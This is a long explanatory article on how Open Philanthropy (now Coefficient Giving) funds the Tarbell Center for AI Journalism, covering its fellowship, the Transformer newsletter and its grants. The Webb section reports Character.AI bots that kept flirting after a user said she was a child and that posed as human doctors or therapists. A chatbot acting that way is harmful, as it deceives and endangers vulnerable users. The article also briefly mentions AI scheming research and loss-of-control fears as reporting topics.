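# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI journalism and the Tarbell Fellowship

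## The funder, its aims and the amounts

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit in San Francisco that funds reporting on artificial intelligence. Its main program, the Tarbell Fellowship, gives journalists three months of training and then a paid nine-month job at an established news organization. The center also awards grants to reporters and news outlets, supports senior writers through residencies, and publishes a newsletter called *Transformer*. About 89% of its publicly recorded funding came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Critics say this lets a single funder with strong views on AI influence how the press covers the subject. The center replies that its donors have no part in editorial decisions.

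### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Tuna, his wife, was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* before turning to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff chose the recipients and Good Ventures supplied most of the money, which is why grant announcements usually describe Open Philanthropy as "recommending" a grant rather than making one. In late 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, alongside an effort to direct money for other wealthy donors too. *Editorial standards and ethics*, published by the center's newsletter, Transformer, identifies the newsletter's main funder as Coefficient Giving, "formerly known as Open Philanthropy".

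Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time, and then donate or choose careers accordingly. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford and charity evaluators in the United States. Its early causes were mostly in global health, such as malaria nets. Over the following decade, many members came to think that preventing global catastrophes mattered at least as much, and they ranked advanced AI among the greatest dangers. Open Philanthropy has long been one of the largest funders of the movement's organizations, though many of its staff and grantees do not call themselves effective altruists.

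Open Philanthropy's concern with AI dates from about 2015. It worries that very capable systems could help small groups build weapons such as engineered pathogens, or could act against their developers' intentions and be hard to stop. It has funded technical research and policy work on these problems, and programs that bring more people into the field. Its journalism funding was at first part of its spending on those programs.

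### From Training for Good to the Tarbell Center

Cillian Crosson started the fellowship in 2022, after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for nonprofits. It is named after Ida Tarbell, whose reporting on Standard Oil helped bring about the company's breakup in 1911. The program first ran under Training for Good, which Crosson had co-founded and which also trained people for careers in European technology policy.

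The separation took several years. In May 2025, the Tarbell Center's page on the donation site Every.org still described it as operating as "Training for Good" through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations on behalf of a group without its own legal status. By December 2025, its Every.org listing was for an independent charity, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc., with a policy of refusing anonymous gifts above $10,000. Adding up the grants therefore requires looking under both names.

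### The grants

In September 2023 Open Philanthropy announced $575,000 for Training for Good to fund the fellowship, cover general running costs, and extend one current fellow's stay. The grant later rose by $424,000. *Training for Good*, Good Ventures' record of the same grant, lists the amount as $999,000, with a note that the figure changed in February 2025. The description of the purpose stayed the same. Because part of the grant could go to Training for Good's other costs, some of it may not have funded journalism.

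| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Program that made the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $999,000 (announced at $575,000) | Tarbell Fellowship; general operating support for Training for Good | Building the community that works on global catastrophic risks |
| November 2024 | $816,000 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| August 2025 | $2,888,000 | Unconfirmed | Building the community that works on global catastrophic risks |
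| Total | $4,703,000 | | |

Open Philanthropy classed the 2023 and 2025 grants as community building rather than AI policy. In 2023 it described community building as "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The choice looks deliberate, because Open Philanthropy filed two other grants to the same organization, Training for Good, under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Good Ventures recorded those two grants, worth $461,069 together, in January 2025. They funded a fellowship that launches careers in EU technology policy.

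A critic can object to this heading in the grants database, since most editors would not want a donor to count their reporters as members of its community. But the heading is also an administrative category, which Open Philanthropy used for many training and career programs, and it gave the funder no say over what a fellow wrote.

The three grants in the table are a small part of the total. Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, many of them in AI safety, also runs Trace, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources. As it stood in November 2026, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry in Trace held 17 grants from 11 funders, worth $25,993,457. Five of the grants, totaling $23,100,930, came from Coefficient Giving:

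- Share of everything received: $23,100,930 ÷ $25,993,457 = 88.9%
- Left over after the three grants in the table: $23,100,930 − $4,703,000 = $18,397,930

If the five include the three in the table, two grants worth about $18.4 million remain. Neither has a known grant page on the grantmaker's own sites, so their dates, individual amounts and purposes are unknown. If Trace counts the 2023 award under Training for Good instead of the center, three grants worth $19,396,930 remain. Either way, roughly four-fifths of what Coefficient Giving has given the center has no public explanation that a reader can easily check. The September 2023 description, the fullest available statement of purpose, covers about 4% of the money.

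In September 2025, the Tarbell Center was asking donors for an additional $6.4 million to pay for its growth in 2026, including a $500,000 pilot of grants to newsrooms. A year later, Tani (2026) reported in Semafor, in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, that the center was pledging $10 million for AI coverage by the end of 2027. The twentyfold increase from the pilot's $500,000 is consistent with a very large grant arriving in between, but does not prove that one did.

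### The other donors

Trace has the rest of the money coming almost entirely from three sources.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 88.9% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8.1% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2.3% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | $39,193 | 0.2% |

Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. His latest gift, $807,000 in September 2026, was for general support. The EA Infrastructure Fund pays for projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its gift was well under 1% of the total but later became an issue in a dispute over NBC News's coverage.

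The 89% figure is approximate because Trace is incomplete. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, last changed in July 2026, lists seven donors missing from Trace, including the Casey & Family Foundation, ACX Grants and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, but gives no amounts for them. Their gifts would have to total about $1.2 million to lower Coefficient Giving's share to 85%, so its share is probably still large even if it isn't exactly 89%.

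Trace also still counts money the Tarbell Center has returned. In September 2026 the center gave back all $28,650 it had raised through Manifund and stopped accepting funds that way, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Excluding that sum leaves Coefficient Giving's share at 89%.

Coefficient Giving, Tallinn, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute account for 99.8% of the recorded money. All four think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and their finances overlap. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical report on the center's backers, noted that the Future of Life Institute had received money from Open Philanthropy. If the other three donors replaced some of Coefficient Giving's share, the center would depend less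 on one organization but almost as much on funders who share this view of AI.

Some of the center's supporters do not think it should try very hard to diversify its funding. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500 through Manifund, wrote in October 2025 that he disliked both the center's pursuit of money from outside Open Philanthropy and its use of matching campaigns, in which a large donor doubles small gifts. He saw both as a tragedy of the commons, because each group that competes for the same small donors leaves less for the others. That is a reasonable complaint from inside the movement, but a news organization also benefits from having many donors because it can more easily refuse any one of them.

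### What the grantmaker has said it wants

Open Philanthropy put very little in writing. The original 2023 grant description is three sentences long. It describes the fellowship as a program for early-career journalists who want to cover emerging technologies, "especially artificial intelligence", says what the money will pay for, and names the focus area. It does not say which stories fellows should pursue, how worried readers should be, or what laws would be desirable. Taken at face value, the aim was to produce more journalists who would join, or at least know, the circle of people working on catastrophic risks.

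Some later evidence suggests that the grantmaker also cares about public communication in itself. In a newsletter from the end of 2025, Coefficient Giving advertised for a program officer to help "build the strategic communications capacity of the AI governance field". Strategic communications usually means advocacy groups and think tanks getting their message across, which is different from reporting, and the job notice did not mention the Tarbell Center. This evidence alone is too weak to treat the journalism grants as part of that effort, but it does show that by then the grantmaker saw a shortage of people able to explain AI policy to the public and was willing to pay to fix it.

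The Future of Life Institute was more specific about topics. Its $150,000 was for the center's small grants to established journalists. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes the purpose as original reporting on "current & future harms from AI". Suggested topics include the inner workings of leading AI companies and the lobbying that shapes AI policy. A donor who asks for reporting on harms limits the range of stories before any reporter pitches one, even if the donor never sees a draft.

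### What the center has said it wants

The Tarbell Center has been much more forthcoming, especially in its 2025 appeal on Manifund. It wrote that advanced AI could arrive within 5 to 20 years and might pose society-wide dangers, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism, systems that escape human control, and mass unemployment. The center wants newsrooms to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change, and it wants every major newsroom to have a dedicated team of reporters who understand those risks in depth.

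The center says it needs donors partly because newsrooms are short of money, so editors keep reporters on the daily news and drop long investigations. Even technology desks that follow AI closely tend to put new models and funding rounds ahead of slower subjects, such as technical research findings or policy in China. As a result, the center thinks, AI companies can quietly break their voluntary safety commitments, since without regulation only reporters are checking. It also thinks industry lobbying goes unexamined, and gives as examples the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry. It adds that early incidents that should serve as warnings get little notice, and that officials make decisions based on poor information.

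The other part of the case is that many journalists doubt AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it. The center thinks this is largely because few have engaged deeply with the evidence, meaning research on whether AI systems do what their makers intend, measurements of how fast their abilities are growing, and the increases in computing power and improvements in algorithms behind that growth.

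A staff shortage would be a reason to fund almost any expensive beat, and a reporter hired to fill the gap might come to any conclusion. The argument from skepticism, by contrast, depends on the expectation that a reporter who learns more is likely to worry more. The center can fairly answer that it wants reporters to read the research, not to agree with it, and its own language about the risks is hedged ("might", "could"). Still, it does not treat well-informed skepticism as a likely result of its training, and this is where its effort to improve coverage comes closest to an effort to influence what reporters conclude.

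Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter and shares many of the center's concerns, reviewed the center for prospective donors in November 2025. He was unsure that AI journalism needed more investment, since there was already a lot of technology reporting and the amount was growing daily. He still thought the center was unusual and would have been content to see it get more money.

The Tarbell Center's ambitions have grown quickly. In the first half of 2025, it hoped to support 1,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2029 and to become comparable in size to the Pulitzer Center, a long-established funder of reporting, according to its Every.org page. By September, its target on Manifund was 10,000 stories by 2030. Neither page explains what makes a story high-quality, so it is hard to know what meeting the target would involve.

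Recruitment serves both the grantmaker's aim of building a community and the center's aim of changing coverage. For its 2025 fellowship, the Tarbell Center advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, for people who "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It argued that people who want to reduce those risks too rarely consider journalism as a career. In the next year's Forum post, the Tarbell Center's *applications for the 2026 tarbell fellowship are open*, the ideal applicant is someone "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", a description that could also fit a skeptic. The current program page, the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, is addressed to journalists and subject-matter experts "interested in covering artificial intelligence", and that description does not mention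 risk. In both Forum posts, the center told applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

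## How the Tarbell Fellowship works and what its reporters have produced

### From application to newsroom

Applications for the 2027-28 fellowship closed on November 22, 2026. Under the Tarbell Center's published timetable, fellows' last day in a newsroom is about 18 months after that deadline.

| Stage | Dates | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Work test | December 2026 to January 2027 | Tarbell Center |
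| First interview | January to February 2027 | Tarbell Center |
| Newsroom interviews | February to March 2027 | Host newsrooms |
| Selection of fellows | Late March 2027 | Tarbell Center and host newsrooms |
| Course in AI and journalism | June 7 to August 6, 2027 | Tarbell Center |
| Summit | August 16 to 20, 2027 (provisional) | Tarbell Center |
| Reporting job | September 2027 to May 2028 | Host newsrooms |

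Applicants do not have to be journalists. In its call for the 2026 class, the Tarbell Center described experience in journalism, technical research or AI governance as "a plus, but not required". Applicants usually do need the right to work where the job is, because the center seldom sponsors visas and needs the newsroom's approval when it does. As of September 2026, the jobs were in Hong Kong, London and five American cities.

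The center screens candidates first. Newsrooms then choose from the remaining group and can reject anyone in it. The center's firewall, its rule against interfering in coverage, applies only once a fellow is reporting. If the work test and first interview favored people who were already worried about AI, the center could affect coverage without seeing a draft. Its 2025 call for applications asked for such people, but later calls dropped that wording.

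The center describes the training as three months long, though the schedule is slightly shorter, with nine weeks of full-time remote study, a one-week gap, and then the summit. The course includes guest lectures and graded assignments. At the summit, fellows attend workshops and meet speakers and one another. The center pays for their travel and accommodation. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*, a notice on a business journalism site, reported that the previous year's summit was held in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most of the leading American AI companies are based.

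Contacts may be as useful to a new reporter as the coursework. *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026) lists access to leading AI researchers among the benefits for the 2027-28 class. Reporters on deadline often call people they have already met, so the choice of researchers could influence whose views reach readers. The access could also simply help fellows get technical details right.

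### Who pays and who edits

The center pays for the placement, and the host newsroom supplies the editors. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), a skeptical Semafor article, reports that people familiar with the arrangement at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns *The Verge*, emphasized that their own editors guide the fellows. None of them would discuss it on the record. *The Verge* largely treats its fellows as junior employees. Cillian Crosson, the center's director, told Semafor that the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles".

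Tani reported no instance of the center interfering in a story and wrote that fellows have "complete editorial independence". Tani's account has some credibility because the same article advised editors to think twice about taking outside money.

A placement can be extended for a year if it goes well. The Tarbell Center has paid for some of these extensions itself, so a fellow could work in a newsroom for 21 months at the center's expense. This gives an editor with a tight budget more time to decide whether the reporter is worth a salary. A fellow who stays on may therefore not be on the newsroom's payroll.

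### Growth in numbers and pay

The fellowship had 7 fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The center planned for 20 in 2026, including five senior fellows with more than five years in journalism.

The range of newsrooms has also changed. For 2025, the Tarbell Center advertised placements at large outlets such as *Time* and the *Los Angeles Times*, and at small specialist publications such as *Platformer*, *ChinaTalk*, *Understanding AI* and *Lawfare*. By the fall of 2026, it listed NPR, CBS News, CNBC, *USA Today*, *Fortune* and *Scientific American* among its partners. Fellows at these outlets can reach people who would not subscribe to a newsletter about AI policy.

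Pay has risen faster than the number of places.

| Call for applicants | Fellows | Senior fellows | Experience required of senior fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Up to $50,000 | Not advertised | Not advertised |
| 2026 | $60,000 to $80,000 | $90,000 to $110,000 | 5 years |
| 2027-28 | $75,000 to $120,000 | $115,000 to $135,000 | 7 years |

The lowest salary in the latest call is 50% higher than the most a fellow could expect under the 2025 call. Salaries vary partly with experience and the cost of living in each city. The new rates could attract reporters who already have jobs and so are less likely to need the center's help to start a career.

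The stipends explain only part of what the center spends. At the ceiling in the 2025 call, that year's class could have cost at most:

- 16 fellows × $50,000 = $800,000
- Share of Open Philanthropy's August 2025 grant of $2,888,000: $800,000 ÷ $2,888,000 = 27.7%

In its September 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center gave a higher maximum stipend of $70,000. At that rate, the total would be $1,120,000, or 39% of the grant. The purpose of the grant is unconfirmed, so possibly none of it went to that class. But even if it paid every stipend in full, more than $1.7 million would have remained for other uses, such as staff, training, extensions, the center's other programs or later classes.

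At the latest rates, a class of the size planned for 2026, with 15 fellows and five senior fellows, would cost between $1.7 million and about $2.5 million if each received the full advertised amount. This is two to three times the 2025 maximum of $800,000, for four more people.

### Effie Webb and the Character.AI investigation

Effie Webb joined the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London, as a fellow in September 2025. Her first big story was about Character.AI, a platform where users create and share chatbots with invented or borrowed personalities. It had tens of millions of monthly users, many of them teenagers.

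*Children and chatbots* (2025), an issue of the Bureau newsletter *The Spark*, describes how Webb did the reporting. While monitoring the site, she found a chatbot called "Bestie Epstein", modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. She started a conversation that quickly turned into a role-play on Epstein's island, with Webb as someone being exploited. She then looked for other harmful bots and found ones portraying school shooters, far-right extremists and "submissive wives". Several, including a "doctor" and a "therapist", implied they were human. Some bots claimed medical qualifications, and one suggested meeting in person.

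The Epstein bot kept flirting after Webb told it she was a child, according to Uncovered's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*, another Bureau newsletter. Webb also interviewed a user who had become addicted to the site as a teenager and sometimes spent twelve hours a day on it. Character.AI replied that it invested "tremendous resources" in safety, and it removed the bots the Bureau flagged.

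On October 29, 2025, about a week after the story came out, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. The Spark called this "a remarkable result". The Bureau has an interest in saying so, because both newsletters also asked readers to become paying members.

The company already faced several lawsuits involving young users, at least one of them connected to a teenager's suicide, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was questioning it and six other companies about their chatbots' effects on children. A year earlier, the BBC had found bots on the platform impersonating two dead British teenagers. Character.AI cited questions from regulators, and a new system for checking ages probably takes more than a week to plan.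 Webb's story deserves full credit for the removal of the bots she flagged, but the lawsuits and regulators probably had more to do with the ban.

Webb had mixed feelings about the ban, which she thought would prevent future harm but which abruptly cut off young people who relied on the bots for company. She began looking into chatbot addiction and withdrawal. Her concern proved partly justified in June 2026, when The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that smaller developers were trying to attract teenagers who were asking on Reddit for alternatives. One platform it examined, Seewa.AI, let users upload photos, about a third of which were tagged "intimate".

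After the investigation, the House of Lords voted in March 2026 to make it a crime for technology companies to fail to keep chatbots safe for children, with directors personally responsible. Uncovered reported that Baroness Kidron, who proposed the change, credited the Bureau with drawing attention to the problem. A Lords amendment needs the agreement of the House of Commons, but the government said it would bring in further regulations.

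Webb also went to Parliament that week, for a discussion in the Lords on misogyny, AI and women's health, and planned to return to talk about chatbots and violence against women. Some newsrooms would consider this too close to advocacy for a reporter, but it is normal practice at the Bureau, which employs an "impact producer" and openly tries to get policymakers to act on its findings. Still, the center had promised in its calls for applicants that journalists can build interest in particular policy proposals, and this is an example.

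Two more of Webb's stories came out in late 2025. In the first, she found scammers on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance services, using AI and stolen credentials to pose as real lawyers. The regulator for solicitors in England and Wales responded with a series of scam alerts, though it has no authority over impostors. The second story, which was mostly about social media rather than AI, drew on nearly 6,000 pages of court filings. These suggested that TikTok, Meta, Google and Snapchat had knowingly built addictive products that harmed children.

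All three stories are about present harm to ordinary people. None depends on the idea that AI might cause a catastrophe, though concern about that is the main reason the center's largest donor funds work in this field. They are also stories an investigative newsroom would want from any technology reporter. A donor hoping to make readers more wary of AI companies might like the first two, but so might parents, lawyers and many people who consider talk of AI catastrophe a distraction.

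Webb has stayed at the Bureau. In July 2026, after her original placement was due to end, Webb and Clayton (2026) reported on Character.AI's settlement with families who had sued it. The story carries a note saying that none of the Bureau's funders has any influence, and links to a full list of them. That September, the Pulitzer Center chose her as one of nine reporters for a different fellowship, worth up to $25,000 over ten months. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accused large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". So a funder that dislikes talk of extinction was willing to back a reporter whom the Tarbell Center had trained.

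Webb's placement is probably one of the program's most successful, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. Other fellows have included Rocket Drew at *The Information*, Aisha Down at the *Guardian*, Vincent Chow at the *South China Morning Post*, Harry Booth at *Time*, Jakub Kraus at *Lawfare* and Nilesh Christopher at the *Los Angeles Times*. A fellow at NBC News wrote the story about OpenAI that later caused a dispute over the center's funding.

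### How good the fellows are

The most detailed praise comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. Several fellows had interviewed him for stories. In September 2025 he wrote, in comments that Manifund republished, that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but asked better questions and wrote better articles. He said they had read the research paper before calling, pressed him on the limitations of his work, and wrote articles with far fewer factual errors than he was used to. He made clear that by "better" he did not mean that they agreed with him.

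Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation when he wrote this, and his organization works on the risks that the center wants reporters to understand. He can also judge only stories about subjects he knows. But a researcher is well placed to notice mistakes about his own research, and an editor with no interest in AI safety would also value the qualities he listed.

Comments from other donors are less informative. Marcus Abramovitch had heard from "a couple people" that they liked the center's reporters, but he also cited Hobbhahn's recommendation as a great sign, so his support is not fully independent of Hobbhahn's. He worried that the center was growing too quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he had done few calculations. Nick Saraev, who makes YouTube videos and gave $1,000, hoped to change public opinion, whereas Hobbhahn, also a donor, valued accuracy. Saraev thought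 that publicly validating ideas such as misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, could make people more concerned about risks they regard as science fiction.

Tani's judgment is useful because he had no stake in the center's fundraising. He thought fellows had produced interesting work and "legitimately newsworthy scoops". He wrote that some of their stories were positive about AI and others criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic is more telling because he also described Open Philanthropy as having ties to that company, so reporters serving their funder's interests would have had a reason not to criticize it.

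Semafor, where Tani works, took a fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani gave no reason. The fellow may have been a poor fit, or Semafor may have become uneasy about the funding, and these explanations would have very different implications for the program. The case shows that a host can end a placement early, which is a stronger safeguard than being able to reject someone at an interview.

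Zvi Mowshowitz, who had doubted that AI journalism needed more investment, also wondered whether people trying to enter the field "even need fellowships". He knew of at least one person the center had sponsored who went on to do good work. The program appealed to him partly because a small amount of money per person could help people establish themselves. That argument has weakened since he made it in November 2025, because the center now offers some fellows more than twice what it offered in its 2025 call.

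The center's best answer to him is its job placement record. In September 2025 it reported that 42% of people who had completed the full-time fellowship had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had stayed with their hosts on extensions paid for by the center, or had left for work outside journalism. The percentage probably describes a small group, since the center had arranged only 25 placements by then and the 16 fellows in the 2025 class were just starting theirs. Some of those who found jobs might have done so without the fellowship. A comparison with applicants who reached the newsroom interviews but were not selected would better show how much difference the fellowship made.

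## Grants to newsletters, newsrooms and podcasts

Besides funding fellowships, the Tarbell Center publishes *Transformer* and gives small grants to individual reporters. Since October 2026, it has also made much larger awards to newsrooms and shows.

### Transformer

Shakeel Hashim started *Transformer* as a weekly newsletter that was mostly his own work. It covers "transformative AI", which it defines as tools that would "radically reshape society", and is written for people who make decisions about AI. A year after the launch, Hashim turned it into a publication with a staff. Jasper Jackson joined as managing editor from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which hosted Effie Webb. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked at Vox and *Wired*, became its San Francisco Bay Area reporter. Jamie Condliffe, a former DealBook editor at the *New York Times*, took charge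 of a new section for outside opinion.

The weekly briefing continued, alongside more reported features. *Transformer* introduced the new version with an article on whether tracking the location of AI chips could stop smugglers, and another on the debate over AI's environmental impact, which Hashim called "often misguided". A third article explained why a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had criticized researchers' tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. *Transformer* thus published criticism of research on one of the AI safety movement's central worries.

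*Transformer* has an official view of AI, which is unusual for a news publication. Its staff believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that transformative AI is close and that it could endanger society, though they do not claim to know how likely this is. The center and its largest donor hold similar views. Hashim has been a journalist and editor at the *Economist* and the technology site *Protocol*, and head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations. *38.4* (Filan, 2025), an interview with Hashim recorded at a workshop for AI safety researchers, covers why AI journalism has so few resources and why reporters and researchers see transformative AI so differently.

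Coefficient Giving provides most of *Transformer*'s funding, and the publication takes no advertising or sponsorship. Under its ethics policy, funders do not choose or review stories, and articles must disclose the relationship when they cover a funder or interview one of its employees. The policy does not mention people whose work the same funder pays for. Coefficient Giving supports many of the researchers and policy groups that a publication about AI risk would naturally quote, so an article could rely on several of its grantees without disclosing the shared funding. The rules on companies are stricter. Staff cannot own individual stocks in the companies they cover, and a reporter married to an employee of an AI company cannot cover that company directly.

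Publishing *Transformer* gives the center a responsibility that paying a fellow's salary does not. A fellow at *Time* or the *Guardian* works for an editor whose job does not depend on the center and who can reject a story or, as Semafor did, end the placement. *Transformer* has no such outside editor, and Hashim sits on the center's leadership team. The policy's promise of editorial independence from the center therefore partly means that Hashim will be independent of an organization he helps run.

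*Transformer* could also lose most of its income if it fell out with Coefficient Giving, whereas a large newspaper that fell out with the center would lose a reporter. This does not show that a donor has ever changed a story. *Transformer* is more open about its backers than many publications, and a regular reader can easily find out who pays for it and what its staff believe. A *Guardian* reader who comes across a fellow's article has less reason to look for that information.

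*Transformer* probably still belongs to the Tarbell Center. In May 2026 its website identified the center as its parent organization, and Civic Tech Field Guide listed it as a center project in July. By October, the main menu on the center's website listed the fellowship, grants and residencies but not *Transformer*. The omission could be an early sign of a separation, or it may only reflect that *Transformer* has its own website.

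### Reporting grants and residencies

The center's reporting grants pay for particular projects by freelancers or staff reporters anywhere in the world. The maximum grant, originally $15,000, had risen to $20,000 by March 2026. According to *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, Creative Writing News' notice for that month's round, the money can cover a journalist's time, travel, data and other costs. Most of it goes to written work, though podcasts and short documentaries are eligible. Applicants can submit up to three pitches, and successful applicants may need a letter of interest from an editor before the center pays them.

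These grants give the center more influence over which stories are reported than the fellowship does. In the fellowship, the center agrees to pay before the host newsroom decides what the fellow will cover. Grant applicants have to describe the story first, and a panel judges it on its potential impact, its likely audience, the applicant's experience and whether the plan is realistic. An editor still decides whether to publish the story. But the center wants to fund stories "that would otherwise go unreported", so if it succeeds, its choice of pitches partly determines which stories get reported.

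The topics have changed over time. The Tarbell Center's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, an early appeal to donors, put harms from AI first, with examples that included sexual deepfakes of children, racial bias and biosecurity. It also asked for investigations of AI companies, stories on policy and lobbying, and explainers, and it welcomed pitches on anything else. By June 2026 there were six areas, as Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, listed them:

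- accountability reporting on the leading AI companies
- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- AI in governments and militaries
- effects on labor
- developments in China

None of the six categories is now devoted to harm. A reporter who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated could propose a story in any of them, and Creative Writing News reported that the panel wanted work that explains AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The categories still favor scrutiny of AI companies, as most investigative editors' lists would.

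The March 2026 panel had five members: Hashim; Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter *Platformer*; Timothy B. Lee, who edits the newsletter *Understanding AI*; Sharon Weinberger of the *Wall Street Journal*; and Scott Rosenberg, formerly of *Axios*. The notice called the panel independent, but Hashim is not, having helped lead the center, and Newton and Lee are only loosely so, because the center had advertised fellowships at both of their newsletters. All five are experienced journalists, and few people know the beat well enough to judge pitches about it. But some of them have their own reasons to want the center's support while they choose which reporters get its money.

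On its Every.org fundraiser, the center lists stories it is proud to have supported, without separating grants from fellows' work. Two were probably funded by grants, because they appeared in countries where the center does not usually place fellows. *Le Monde* in France published one on how to evaluate the safety of AI models. Solomon, an investigative outlet in Greece, published the other, about an American AI company that avoided fines and defied regulators across Europe. The list also includes a *FedScoop* report on signs that a US government agency was interested in Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, and a *Wired* feature about people betting on AI gambling agents, a subject with little obvious connection to catastrophe or regulation.

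In a review that Manifund reprinted, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the center will "sponsor article placement" and thought the price seemed reasonable. The grants pay for reporting, and the outlet can turn the story down, so they don't buy space in a newspaper as the phrase suggests. The wording is still revealing because a sympathetic reviewer used it to describe the grants to possible donors, and an independent newsroom should not promise donors that articles will be placed.

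Residencies pay for senior writers to do longer investigations, learn about AI and pursue what the Tarbell Center calls "entrepreneurial projects". A resident could therefore plan a new publication as well as write for an existing one. Neither that appeal nor the later fundraiser names a resident, so the residencies are harder to assess than the fellowships.

### How much the center gave before October 2026

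Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, put the center's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years, in grants of $1,000 to $20,000. The article is an AI-drafted summary of Semafor's reporting, edited by a person, and its total is difficult to reconcile with the center's own plans. In its Every.org fundraiser, the center said it would distribute $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025 alone:

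- Left for the rest of the four years: $400,000 − $350,000 = $50,000

The $400,000 is very little for a period that included at least two more rounds in 2026. The center may have given out less than it planned in 2025, or the figure may leave out some awards. The figure cannot include fellows' pay, since the 2025 class alone could have cost up to twice as much. It is best treated as an unconfirmed estimate for small grants. Even if the true total was double, the center had been spending far less on these grants than it now intends to give newsrooms.

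### The $10 million fund

In October 2026 the center announced institutional grants, which support organizations instead of individual stories. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reported that the center aims to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. That is well over a third of the center's total recorded funding since 2022.

| | Reporting grant | Institutional grant |
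|---|---|---|
| Usual size | $1,000 to $20,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| Recipient | A journalist or small team | A newsroom, media venture or series |
| What it supports | A particular project | A reporting team, investigative unit, AI section or show |
| What the center chooses | The pitch | The organization or series |

The center may also give several million dollars to selected projects, according to Abu-Fadel. Crosson told Semafor that newsrooms need resources to cover AI well, and that the fund would let the center support a wider range of perspectives. Both claims are plausible. A newsroom with its own AI team does not have to wait for a fellow, and it can assign several people to an investigation that takes months. The center gives up some control over the stories because it does not approve each one in advance.

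The center may also gain influence if newsrooms come to depend on its money. A $15,000 grant for a story ends when the story does, but a newsroom that hires three people with $500,000 needs new money to pay them when the grant runs out. If the center is the most likely source, editors have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody at the center ever asks about coverage. Grants that last several years, or that shrink gradually while the newsroom finds other income, would reduce this problem.

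The fund's priorities overlap with those of the reporting grants. They include explainers, accountability reporting on leading AI companies, and coverage of AI incidents, China, the labor market, and policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union. They also include AI's "transformative potential", which could cover benefits such as new medicines as well as dangers.

The political priority is the most likely to cause an argument. Roush lists "investigations into lobbying and campaign financing", which would cover anyone who spends money to influence AI policy. Abu-Fadel describes the aim more narrowly, as examining how AI companies and political groups aligned with them influence American politics and regulation. The difference matters because others also try to influence policy, including the Future of Life Institute, one of the center's donors. If the fund paid for investigations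 of the industry's political spending but not the safety movement's, the coverage would be lopsided even if every story were accurate. An early grant for reporting on both would be good evidence that the center wants the wider range of perspectives Crosson described.

### NPR, Machine Gods and Casey Newton

The first two awards both involve NPR, the American public radio network. Its Power and Influence desk received $250,000 to expand its coverage of how AI affects politics, money and power. *Machine Gods*, a new video podcast by Newton and Kevin Roose, received $480,000. The two previously hosted *Hard Fork*, a technology podcast from the *New York Times*. They planned to release the new show twice a week from October 2026, in partnership with NPR and free to the audience. The award is larger than the center's entire earlier grantmaking, if the $400,000 estimate is right. Spread over a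 year of episodes, it would come to about $4,600 each:

- 2 episodes × 52 weeks = 104 episodes
- $480,000 ÷ 104 = $4,615

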